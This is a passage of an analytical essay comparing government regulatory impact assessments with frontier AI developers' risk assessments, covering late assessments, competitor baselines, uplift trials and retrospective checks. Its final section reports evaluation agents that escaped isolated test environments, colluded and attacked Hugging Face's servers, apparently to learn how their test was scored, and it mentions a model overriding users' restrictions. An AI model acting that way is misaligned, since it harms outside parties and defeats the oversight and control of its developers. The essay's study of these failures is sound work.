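|---|---|---|
| More conservative | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| More liberal | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Under each president, the agencies closer to his politics explained themselves less. Trust between a president and an agency might reverse when the presidency changed hands, as Posner predicted, but the threat of lawsuits wouldn't obviously do so. The quality of the analysis showed no such pattern, so presidents seem to have accepted less explanation from agencies they trusted, but not worse analysis.

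The other theories also get mixed support. Rules that attracted more public comments tended to come with better explanations, as McCubbins and colleagues would expect. But Ellig estimates that this held only up to roughly 140,000 comments, beyond which more comments went with worse explanations. Comments on that scale often come from mass postcard and email campaigns, which add little information.

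The model implies that analysts should work less hard when Congress has already settled the matter, and one of the economists told Williams that this was their usual approach. The RIAs' scores show little sign of it. They averaged 10.2 out of 20 when a law required the agency to issue a rule and 11.1 when it didn't, and the difference disappeared once Ellig controlled for other factors. RIAs averaged 9.2 when a law fixed how strict the rule had to be and 10.9 when it didn't, but this larger gap was marginally significant in only one of his four main statistical tests. Perhaps reviewers expected a similar minimum from everybody, or agencies had often made up their minds even when Congress had left them a choice.

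Agencies' own claims to have used analysis also warrant some caution. Agencies were more likely to make them about a president's signature policies, homeland security under Bush and health care under Obama. In his testimony the year before, Ellig had complained that both administrations let very incomplete analyses through for some rules in these areas. An agency under pressure to deliver a rule has an incentive to say that the evidence supports it. Ellig thinks false claims are probably rare overall, since most agencies claimed so little.

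### Late assessments and rushed rules

Dates can sometimes show whether a decision came before its assessment, even when testimony can't. In *Government impact assessments increasingly poor quality and too late* (2023), Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) reported that departments were submitting significantly more assessments late. Some arrived when the legislation was already before Parliament. The RPC had also given red ratings to assessments of eight measures since 2021, after giving none between 2016 and 2020.

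An assessment that arrives at this stage is too late to inform the minister's decision to introduce the bill, but it may still inform Parliament's decision on whether to pass it. Late submission also doesn't prove that the minister decided without analysis, because officials may have briefed the minister from a good draft and then taken months to tidy it up for the committee.

The draft's quality helps to distinguish these possibilities. A department that had done good analysis before the decision could still submit it late. The business department submitted its assessment of the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Bill late, and the RPC then rated it unfit for purpose. Together, though not separately, these facts suggest that ministers had no adequate assessment when they chose the policy. Haste is easier to excuse in some cases. The Energy Prices Bill also got a red rating, but the government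 introduced it during an energy crisis.

In the United States, haste has its clearest effect on "midnight" rules, which agencies complete between a presidential election and the inauguration. The Bush administration's midnight rules had average quality scores of 10.4 or 11.2, depending on when OIRA cleared the proposal, compared with 12.3 for most of its other rules. Agencies were also much worse at explaining what part net benefits had played in their decisions, scoring 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for these rules, compared with 4.0.

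Deadlines that Congress writes into law, by contrast, had no clear relationship with quality. Agencies miss about half of these deadlines, so they may not feel much pressure from them, whereas they can't postpone an inauguration. Likewise, whether a launch date puts pressure on an AI company's safety assessment should depend on whether the company is willing to move the date.

### The order of events at AI developers

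An assessment can leave out the most important option, not using the system, from the start. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, argues that regulating AI through risk assessments already involves a choice to develop and use it. The assessor then looks for ways to fix a system and is less likely to ask whether anyone should use it. Her examples are general AI rules, such as the European Union's draft AI Act, not the frameworks of frontier developers. Most of those frameworks do allow for a refusal, because they include conditions for halting deployment. But a company that has just paid to train a model has an obvious reason to prefer fixing it to halting its deployment.

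The table sets five releases from 2025 and 2026 beside the assessments and the changes in the developers' frameworks.

| Model | Release | Assessment | Framework change around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Before the pilot report | Pilot sabotage report and METR's review, October 2025 | Not relevant to the pilot |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No system card at release | August 2025: xAI's final framework omits cyberattack thresholds that the model exceeded |
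| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weeks before METR's March 2026 review | Anthropic's reports, February 2026; METR's reviews, March and May | February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause even if competitors don't |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview in June 2026, release in July | Ratings under OpenAI's older framework, but no published tiers under the new one | May 2026: OpenAI publishes the new framework |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical rating for cybersecurity, announced before release | August 2026: OpenAI is revising its older framework |

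Grok 4 is the most suspicious case. xAI dropped the cyberattack thresholds from its draft framework, and a threshold can't constrain a release if the developer removes it once a model has crossed it. The missing system card adds to the suspicion. Still, a company is entitled to revise a draft, and xAI may have had sound technical reasons for dropping the thresholds.

The sequence for GPT-6 Astra suggests the opposite. OpenAI was revising its framework, but it still gave the model the Critical rating before release and said this required stronger safeguards. Of the five cases, this is the best evidence that an assessment affected the terms of a release. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that OpenAI had not already planned those safeguards, or that it had delayed the launch to finish them.

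For Claude Opus 4.6, the outside reviews were late, but Anthropic's own assessment may not have been. The date on a report is when the company published it, and the analysis could be much older. Anthropic might have reached its conclusion before the release and written it up in February.

Anthropic's change to its pause promise in the same month could make later assessments matter less. Under the old promise, a bad enough finding obliged Anthropic to pause development whatever its competitors did. Without that promise, the same finding is less likely to change what the company does, which in the model means a lower chance that the analysis will bring a benefit. The change doesn't look like a way to get a failing AI system released, because Anthropic judged the system's risk to be very low.

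The framework came out before GPT-5.6, which is the right order. If OpenAI worked out the unpublished tiers privately and used them in its decision, the assessment was useful to OpenAI but didn't inform anyone else.

Anthropic's pilot report was performative only with respect to the release of Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic could still use what it learned from METR's questions about its training for the next model.

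A developer can also choose a convenient reading of its framework without editing the published text. When the framework allows two readings, the developer can wait for the test results before deciding which one it meant. OpenAI may always have understood its ambiguous requirement for extra safeguards in the way it described during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the ambiguity would also have let it choose that reading after seeing the results.

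For some risks, even an assessment published before release is late. A model could begin sabotaging research or poisoning its successors' training data as soon as the developer's own staff start using it, which is usually before customers get it. The decision that matters for this risk is whether to allow internal use.

### Time for testers

The time outside evaluators get is weak evidence that launch schedules limit their testing. METR had ten business days for its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. It spent about two months on the pilot review and eleven weeks on its study of research speed, and no release depended on either. But a study of a whole company's research would take longer than a few tests of one model anyway, and METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report was brief even though no launch depended on it.

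Williams's interviews would be a good template for getting stronger evidence. He asked about pressure to make analysis conform to a decision, and whether managers had decided before the analysis was complete. A researcher could ask safety staff at AI companies the same questions in confidence, along with when the company fixed its launch date and what test result would have changed it. The staff would have their own biases, since people who test models probably think tests should count for more. The most informative answers would be specific enough to check against dated messages or drafts.

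### Late publication or a settled decision?

Publishing an assessment late does not by itself show that it was written to justify a decision already made. The case for that is much stronger if the assessment is also poor, if its author moved a threshold after seeing the result, or if a manager told an analyst which numbers to produce. An early date doesn't prove that an assessment influenced the decision, either. The FDA's economists knew from the beginning that the seafood rule would bring few benefits, and the agency went ahead anyway.

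Evidence that an assessment influenced a decision usually has to come from a change in that decision. If a developer planned to release a model to everybody, got a worrying result and released it only to a few customers, the assessment probably mattered, even if the public read it a month later. But the published documents could look exactly the same if the developer had planned the limited release all along, so an outsider would need to see the earlier plan to tell the difference.

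Late assessments may be more useful for AI models than for regulations. Once companies have bought equipment to comply with a rule, it is too late to save most of the money by finding that a different rule would have been better. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, so an assessment published after release can inform the decision to keep it available. This doesn't apply if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

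## Baselines and controlled trials: compared with what?

An assessment finished in good time can still mislead if its author uses the wrong baseline and so misestimates the size of the effect.

The American catfish rule is a good example of why the baseline matters. To estimate the benefit of inspecting fish, an analyst can multiply the number of illnesses expected without inspection, which is the baseline, by the share that inspection would prevent. Suppose the baseline is 20 illnesses a year and inspection would prevent half of them, or 10. If the analyst wrongly puts the baseline at 4,000, the same inspections appear to prevent 2,000.

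The Department of Agriculture made this kind of mistake when it used the salmonella rate for chickens to estimate the risk from catfish. Nobody traces most salmonella cases to a particular food, so catfish had probably caused more illnesses than were recorded, but data on chickens couldn't show how many more. Ellig adds that Congress had required the catfish inspections through an amendment to a 2008 farm bill, without a committee hearing or a debate. The Senate voted to overturn the rule in 2016, and he thinks an honest estimate of the risk would have helped lawmakers decide.

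A good baseline can also point to better alternatives. In 2015 the FDA finalised a safety rule for pet food and livestock feed. Of the confirmed salmonella cases from 2007 to 2013 that didn't come from human food, most came from pets and household livestock. Only 8% came from pet food, so even a perfect pet food rule could have prevented no more than that. With these figures, the FDA might have considered encouraging people to wash their hands after touching animals, or leaving livestock feed out of the rule. But the analysis it did while developing the rule contained no estimate of the benefits.

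The Mercatus Report Card found that weak baselines were common. Of the 130 rules it evaluated, 22 had a reasonably thorough baseline, 34 had a seriously deficient one, and the other 74 fell in between.

### One test result, five baselines

For AI, a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose 12% of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the help of a new model. The table compares this result with five baselines, using invented figures.

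| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Books, with no AI or internet | 1% | 11 points |
| Internet search, with AI blocked | 4% | 8 points |
| The developer's own model from a year ago | 8% | 4 points |
| The best model with downloadable weights | 11% | 1 point |
| A competitor's current model | 12% | Nothing |

A developer could truthfully report that its model makes success twelve times as likely, three times as likely or no more likely at all.

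Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) assesses Beam, the American company's first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Beam scored 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, on which human experts scored 21.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, it scored 61%, about twice the reference score for experts and the highest of the 13 open-weight models compared. Yet Reflection AI rated the biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available, had scored 50.5% on the virology test, and another had scored 56.4%.

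The rating follows from the baseline. If Reflection AI had compared Beam with internet search, the same knowledge scores would have been a reason for concern. Beam did come only eleventh out of 13 on two longer biology tasks, and it refused high-risk biological requests more often than all but one of the other models. But anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less.

Reflection AI named its baseline and tested a dozen other models against it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, but says most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

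### Measuring risk against competitors

There is a good argument for including competitors' models in the baseline. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what would happen if it didn't. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, the baseline should include that help, just as the baseline for a rule on factory smoke should include the replacement of old boilers that would happen anyway.

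The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, has examined how companies use this argument. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also press the US government to regulate.
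- OpenAI might do the same, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
- Google DeepMind might accept weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.
- Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- Microsoft counted open-weight models among the tools it compared its own with.
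- Amazon compared its models with "existing tools, such as internet search", which might include other models.

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision.

Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, partly because nobody can estimate the absolute chance of a catastrophe well. They also accept that extra safeguards on one model may achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them, and that safeguards take time and money. But they object to using a competitor as the baseline. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by showing that another airline had killed more passengers.

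To use the argument honestly, a developer would have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are. This is hard to know even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter safeguards without having established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor may also keep some of its safeguards secret, which would lead outsiders to underestimate them, and companies under commercial pressure have an incentive to underestimate them too.

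Even if the developer judged its competitor correctly, lowering its own safeguards could increase the total risk. A criminal might not know about the competitor's model, might find it hard to use, or might get more from combining the two models than from either alone. The risk of accidents, such as harmful medical advice, grows with the number of people using an unsafe model. Each model also adds to the risk of loss of control. If two independent models each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2%.

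Meta's framework says that a model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies' models could each make the same attack possible, neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to a man who works in five asbestos mines when exposure in any two is enough to make him ill. Each mine owner could say that its own dust made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

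### How small increases add up

A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose each new model is allowed to carry up to 10% more risk than the last one. If every release uses the full allowance, risk is 61% higher after five releases (1.1 to the fifth power is 1.61) and more than double after eight, although every release passed. With the same 10% limit and a fixed baseline, the second release would have failed because its risk was 21% above the baseline.

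*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both warn of this danger, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Several companies can produce it together without any intending to. For example, Beam is now part of the open-weight baseline, so the next developer can compare its model with Beam. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's marks because the company's third framework lets it justify deploying a model based on the model's marginal risk relative to competitors.

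If every developer promised, as OpenAI has, to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to, the one with the weakest safeguards would have no weaker competitor to follow. That would limit the problem, but one company without such a rule could still lower the standard for the rest.

Fixed baselines, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, prevent the ratchet. But once every leading model far exceeds those tools, the comparison can't distinguish a release that adds a lot of risk from one that adds almost none. A developer could solve this by reporting both the increase since a fixed date and the increase over what is already available.

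### Trials with and without a model

Uplift trials measure the baseline directly, because one group works without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, because the word alone doesn't specify how a study was designed or what it estimated.

Five studies published in 2026 vary widely in design. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al.) put novices in a real laboratory, in a trial run by the research organisation Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al.) gave people biology problems to solve at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al.) tested an unreleased Amazon model by asking people to write plans for attacks with four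 categories of weapon. Reflection AI ran a small trial of Beam. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* concerned AI research instead of weapons.

| Study | People and task | Comparison group | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet without AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | No significant difference (P = 0.76) |
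| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, computer-based problems | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, written plans | Internet search | Material uplift for radiological weapons only | Had to be significant and at least 10% of the scale |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices, a written plan | Kimi K3 | Average score of 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 | Not significant |
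| METR | Eight hours making a program for training a model run faster | An older Anthropic model | Matched the older model's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours | A pilot |

### Why the laboratory trial found so little

Active Site's trial has the strongest design of these. Active Site assigned people at random, registered its main question in advance and hid from the assessors which group each sample came from. Participants in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests switched off.

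But "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people finished in either group (4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without). If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results suggest some benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Their pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models may therefore have had no effect or more than doubled the chance of success, but they are unlikely to have quadrupled it.

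Small improvements also matter more when a task has many steps. If help raises the chance of success at each of three independent steps from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. In a trial of this size, about ten people would finish instead of five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from about the same time. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The trials differ in other ways too. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random, and a few found some of the questions online. These weaknesses might have changed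 the effect, but they probably couldn't account for most of a fourfold difference.

Trials with novices may also understate the risk, because models working alone often did better on the computer tasks than novices using them. If a future attacker hands the whole digital part of a task to an AI agent, a trial in which novices ask a chatbot questions won't measure what that attacker can do.

The laboratory result already applies less well to newer models. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before it ended. Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It concluded that the models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

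Rodriguez and colleagues found that on one task, only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and the right method. The original analysis had suggested that 56 had chosen the right materials, and because only 12 succeeded, hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Dividing by 29 instead of 56, the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Bad advice from the models had probably stopped many of the others before their laboratory skill was tested. A trial that repeated the design with current models could therefore find a larger effect, so the 2025 result is not a reassuring baseline for a model released now.

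### What a developer's own trial can show

Amazon's study has the most participants and the clearest link to a decision. Gupta and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, partly to prevent post-hoc rationalisation. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. After the radiological result crossed the threshold, Amazon added training data and updated its content filters, apparently in response. It retested the model before wider release and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

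The study also shows that a model can give high-quality answers without providing material uplift. Experts rated 69% of the chemical plans written with the model as equal to expert instruction or better, but Amazon found no material uplift in that category because people with internet search did nearly as well on the key measures. A developer that graded only the model's output would have had nothing to compare the 69% with.

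Even this study lacks one baseline. It measured how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing plan. For the second measure, participants wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model the next. No group revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day. Amazon required both effects before it declared uplift material, so this flaw alone could not cause a false alarm. But under that rule, a model could help a lot with new plans and still pass because it added little to existing ones.

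Reflection AI's trial is much harder to interpret. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial had no group without AI, so nobody can tell whether Kimi K3 helped that person or they would have done well anyway. The low scores with Beam are mildly reassuring whatever a group without AI would have scored, since nobody can score below zero. But even if none of ten people produces a good plan, the true share of people who could might still be as high as 26%.

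METR compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. This makes sense for measuring progress between models, and few researchers now work without AI, but it doesn't measure AI's total effect. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, a further speed-up of 1.8 times would make them 2.7 times as fast. An evaluator would need the total effect to apply the threshold for faster AI research in Anthropic's framework, because that threshold refers to a time before AI contributed much.

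### What developers mostly rely on

Trials like Amazon's are still the exception. Anthropic ran very small trials with novices, perhaps eight to ten people, for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues report that the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied heavily on automated tests and the opinions of a few experts. Reflection AI based its rating of Beam's chemical risk mainly on a multiple-choice test, with no human trial.

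Benchmark scores can't replace a trial, even when human experts' scores are included, because they compare a model's knowledge with an expert's and don't measure how much a novice gains from using the model. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on one benchmark, yet novices with access to o3 and similar models did no better than the control group at completing Active Site's core tasks. Benchmarks have also become less useful for comparing models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks no longer provide information, though the hardest ones still do.

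Time is part of the reason. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors wrote for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A laboratory trial takes months, and a developer may release a better model before the results come out. Studies of written plans are quicker, and Amazon ran one with more than 500 people on an unreleased model. For a large developer, lack of time is therefore a better excuse for having no laboratory trial than for having no control group at all.

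A developer can also act cautiously without good evidence. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a reasonable response to a missing baseline, but it would be unreasonable to treat the same uncertainty as a sign that the marginal risk is low.

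The best AI practice is ahead of government practice in its use of control groups. Most RIAs have never had a randomised control group, because an agency usually can't impose a rule on a random half of an industry before deciding whether to adopt it. The agency has to estimate what would happen without the rule. A developer can give its model to some volunteers and withhold it from others before release. But the trial covers only a stand-in task, and it can't measure how many people would attempt the real one. The developer also needs that number to estimate the total danger, and if it guesses badly it could repeat the catfish error.

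Measuring the baseline can still correct a large mistake. When Active Site planned its trial, it assumed that 18.8% of people with only the internet would complete the core tasks. A separate panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual figure without AI was 6.6%. An assessment that relied on the experts' forecasts, as an RIA often must, would have put the baseline at nearly twice its true level and predicted a large effect from AI that the trial did not find.

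## Predictions checked against what happened

Active Site's trial showed within months that the expert forecasters were wrong. Governments can check their predictions too, by returning to a rule some years later and comparing its actual costs and benefits with those the RIA predicted. These retrospective reviews are rare, but there are enough to give a rough idea of how accurate RIAs are.

### How accurate the estimates were

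*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted costs with later estimates for 28 rules. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. Their estimates of the cost per tonne of pollution removed were more accurate. Many of the errors in the totals came from rules removing less pollution than expected, partly because some firms didn't comply. Overestimating how much pollution a rule will remove can inflate both the costs and the benefits in an RIA. In 2005, OMB reviewed comparisons for 47 rules and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, especially benefits.

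Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised nine newer case studies from a project at the research institute Resources for the Future. Their 34 comparisons of predictions with outcomes suggested a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Such errors need not make a rule look much better than it is. If an agency predicts costs of $100 million and benefits of $150 million, and both turn out to be a fifth lower, benefits are still one and a half times costs, although the net benefit falls from $50 million to $40 million.

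The cost results are surprising because agencies are tempted to play down costs. Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, suggest that agencies might overestimate costs because businesses that oppose a rule supply high estimates, then find cheaper ways to comply once it takes effect.

A small average error can hide large individual ones, as some of Morgenstern's cases show.

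| Rule | What the agency expected | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on toxic releases from pulp and paper mills | Less chloroform | Almost exactly the predicted cut |
| The same limits | Less benzene and other volatile compounds | About half the predicted cut |
| The same limits | Less particulate matter | No significant cut |
| Renewable fuel standard | A modest effect on fuel prices | An upper-bound measure of the cost reached 15 times the EPA's estimate |

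The researchers who studied the fuel standard said the EPA had underestimated its cost because the agency hadn't allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels and the equipment to supply them, or for how uncertain oil and biofuel prices were. They measured the cost by the market price of biofuel credits. Speculation had probably raised that price, but average prices also implied costs well above the EPA's estimate.

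Retrospective studies can also find effects that nobody was looking for. The EPA's acid rain programme let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. In 2002, plants in the more crowded eastern states were using permits from plants west of the Mississippi. Health damage that year was several billion dollars higher than if each plant had kept to its own allocation, which a review of total emissions alone would have missed.

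### Attributing an outcome to a rule

The later figures are estimates too, because researchers have to work out how much of an outcome to attribute to the rule. Suppose the mills covered by a rule cut their emissions from 100 tonnes to 60, while similar mills outside it went from 100 to 80. The rule probably removed about 20 tonnes, not 40, because the covered mills would probably have cut about 20 tonnes without it, as the other mills did. The study of paper mills used a comparison group like this.

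Comparing regulated mills with exempt ones can fail if the two groups compete. If the exempt mills take business from the regulated ones, they will produce and pollute more, which makes the rule look more effective than it was. Morgenstern considers establishing a credible baseline the hardest part of a retrospective study.

The rules that researchers study also aren't typical. Morgenstern's project planned to examine whole classes of rules, such as all the limits on toxic air pollution under one section of the Clean Air Act, but problems with the data made this impossible. It chose most of its cases through two competitions whose criteria included originality. Researchers may also prefer rules that are likely to yield a publishable result. The average error in these 34 comparisons therefore may not apply to RIAs in general.

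### Reviews that governments don't carry out

An agency can make a later review much easier by saying in advance what it will measure. President Carter required such plans, but later presidents dropped the requirement. The Mercatus scorers looked for plans in 108 rules proposed from 2008 to 2012 and found only one that was reasonably complete. Agencies averaged 2.8 out of 10 here, their lowest average for any criterion. Ellig writes that most agencies had suitable data or could have turned their analysis into measurable goals, so a lack of information doesn't explain the missing plans.

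British government departments usually have five years to review a rule, but Gibson and Kenche report that departments complete fewer than 40% of these reviews on time. In 2023, auditors found a backlog of 63 reviews at the environment department alone. Another watchdog found no published review for 82% of environmental regulations, although some reviews may not have been due yet.

Departments also tend to review minor rules rather than major ones. Foster (2017), in *Stretched departments struggling to produce evidence for regulatory changes*, reported that the Regulatory Policy Committee had seen only 28 reviews in 2016, mostly of measures with little impact. Major changes, including pension reforms, had not been adequately monitored. The department that introduced a rule normally writes the review, and it gains little politically from publicising its own mistakes.

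Australia completes close to 100% of the reviews it requires. Its Office of Impact Analysis publishes a list of those still due and uses pressure from the prime minister to chase late ministers. But Australia requires far fewer reviews than Britain, mainly for rules that substantially affect the economy or whose original assessment was missing or inadequate.

Even when a review happens on time, there may be no predictions to check. Gibson and Kenche cite a study which found that the European Commission often hadn't quantified the effects of its laws, so it couldn't use later evaluations to verify its original assessments.

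Environmental impact statements, which predict how a project such as a dam or steelworks will affect its surroundings, have the same problem. In the 1980s, Ronald Bisset and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen tried to check nearly 800 predictions from the assessments of four large British developments. They could check only about a tenth. Many of the others were too vague, and for some, nobody had collected the necessary data. Most of the predictions they could check were probably accurate.

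Ralf Buckley got a less favourable result for Australian projects in *How Accurate Are Environmental Impact Predictions?* (1991). The testable predictions were only 44% accurate on average, where 100% would mean the actual impact matched the prediction exactly. They were less accurate when the actual impact was worse than predicted.

### Which AI claims can be tested

AI risk assessments also contain a mixture of claims that somebody could test later and claims that nobody could.

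| Claim | What would count against it | Why it might survive even if false |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do a certain task | Somebody gets the model to do it | Nobody has tried hard enough |
| A safeguard works | A breach, or more failures than the developer predicted | Nobody notices the breaches |
| The model won't cross a threshold before a certain date | A measurement above the threshold before then | The measurement is poor, or the developer moves the threshold |
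| The risk is "very low", with no number or period | Almost nothing short of a catastrophe | A catastrophe may not happen even if the risk is high |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card gives a good example of a testable claim about safeguards. Before release, OpenAI took representative recent user conversations with an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and removed identifying details. It had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer for each conversation and used automatic labels to estimate how often the answers contained forbidden material. After release, OpenAI could label GPT-5.5's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

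A difference wouldn't prove that the prediction was careless, because users might have started asking for different things. OpenAI, which warns about such changes in the card, could allow for them by having the older model answer a sample of the new conversations. If the older model's rate had also risen, the change in users would probably explain at least part of the difference. The older model would play the same role as the exempt paper mills.

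Claims about thresholds are testable if the developer says what it will measure. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, a claim specific enough for METR to investigate by November. Anthropic also called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", but it's hard to say what could have shown that to be wrong.

Adding a numerical probability would be of limited help in checking these predictions. If developers made 1,000 independent claims that the chance of some disaster was 1%, we would expect about ten disasters, and 50 would show that the developers were overconfident. But there are only a few frontier developers, their models are similar, and even one such disaster would be unacceptable.

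It is more practical to test the claims the conclusion depends on. Suppose a developer says the risk is very low because its monitors would catch 95% of sabotage attempts. A team could stage 100 varied attempts, and the developer would have to reconsider if the monitors caught only 70. This is also why it was so useful for METR to ask Anthropic to identify its critical evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

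In July 2026, an incident tested OpenAI's assessments much harder than anyone had planned. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity evaluation in which tens of thousands of AI agents were supposed to break into software inside isolated environments. Unintended faults in the evaluation made some agents' tasks impossible. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its evaluation.

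METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best independent account of what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

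According to the first reports, the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored it. That correction came within weeks, and it shows that the first account of an outcome can also be revised.

OpenAI's earlier publications did better on some points than on others.

| What OpenAI had published | What happened | How the claim fared |
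|---|---|---|
| Its tests took place under strict control (California's summary of its assurances) | Agents got out, and Hugging Face noticed first | Badly |
| GPT-5.6 was High, not Critical, for cybersecurity | Agents carried out a real attack without human direction | Perhaps too low |
| GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks | The same attack | Not refuted, because the model could be good at both |
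| Evidence that GPT-5.6 tended to override users' restrictions | Agents knowingly went beyond their tasks | Well |
| No tier for loss of control | Agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days | Nothing to check |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card used the comparison between fixing and attacking to argue for giving customers broad access. The comparison therefore mostly concerned what customers might do with a model that had its safeguards in place. The attack came from OpenAI's own agents during testing, when the company removes some of those safeguards. Even an accurate assessment of the risk from customers would have given little warning of the attack.

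OpenAI knew that its own use of a model could be dangerous, since its *GPT-5.5* card already had a section on misalignment and internal deployment. The closest thing to a prediction of the attack was probably the evidence about restrictions in the GPT-5.6 card, which Mowshowitz noticed while the model was available only to selected customers. OpenAI's Micah Carroll also drew attention to the model's misbehaviour in coding tasks. That warning was right about how the models would behave, but it didn't cover the chance of an attack or what OpenAI should do about one.

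OpenAI could have filled this gap by publishing the loss-of-control tier for GPT-5.6, but Forlini reported that it never did. Even if the tier had been wrong, it would have shown what OpenAI expected.

### Was the cybersecurity rating too low?

According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra that rating, it said the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The agents in the July attack had already found an unknown flaw and needed no guidance.

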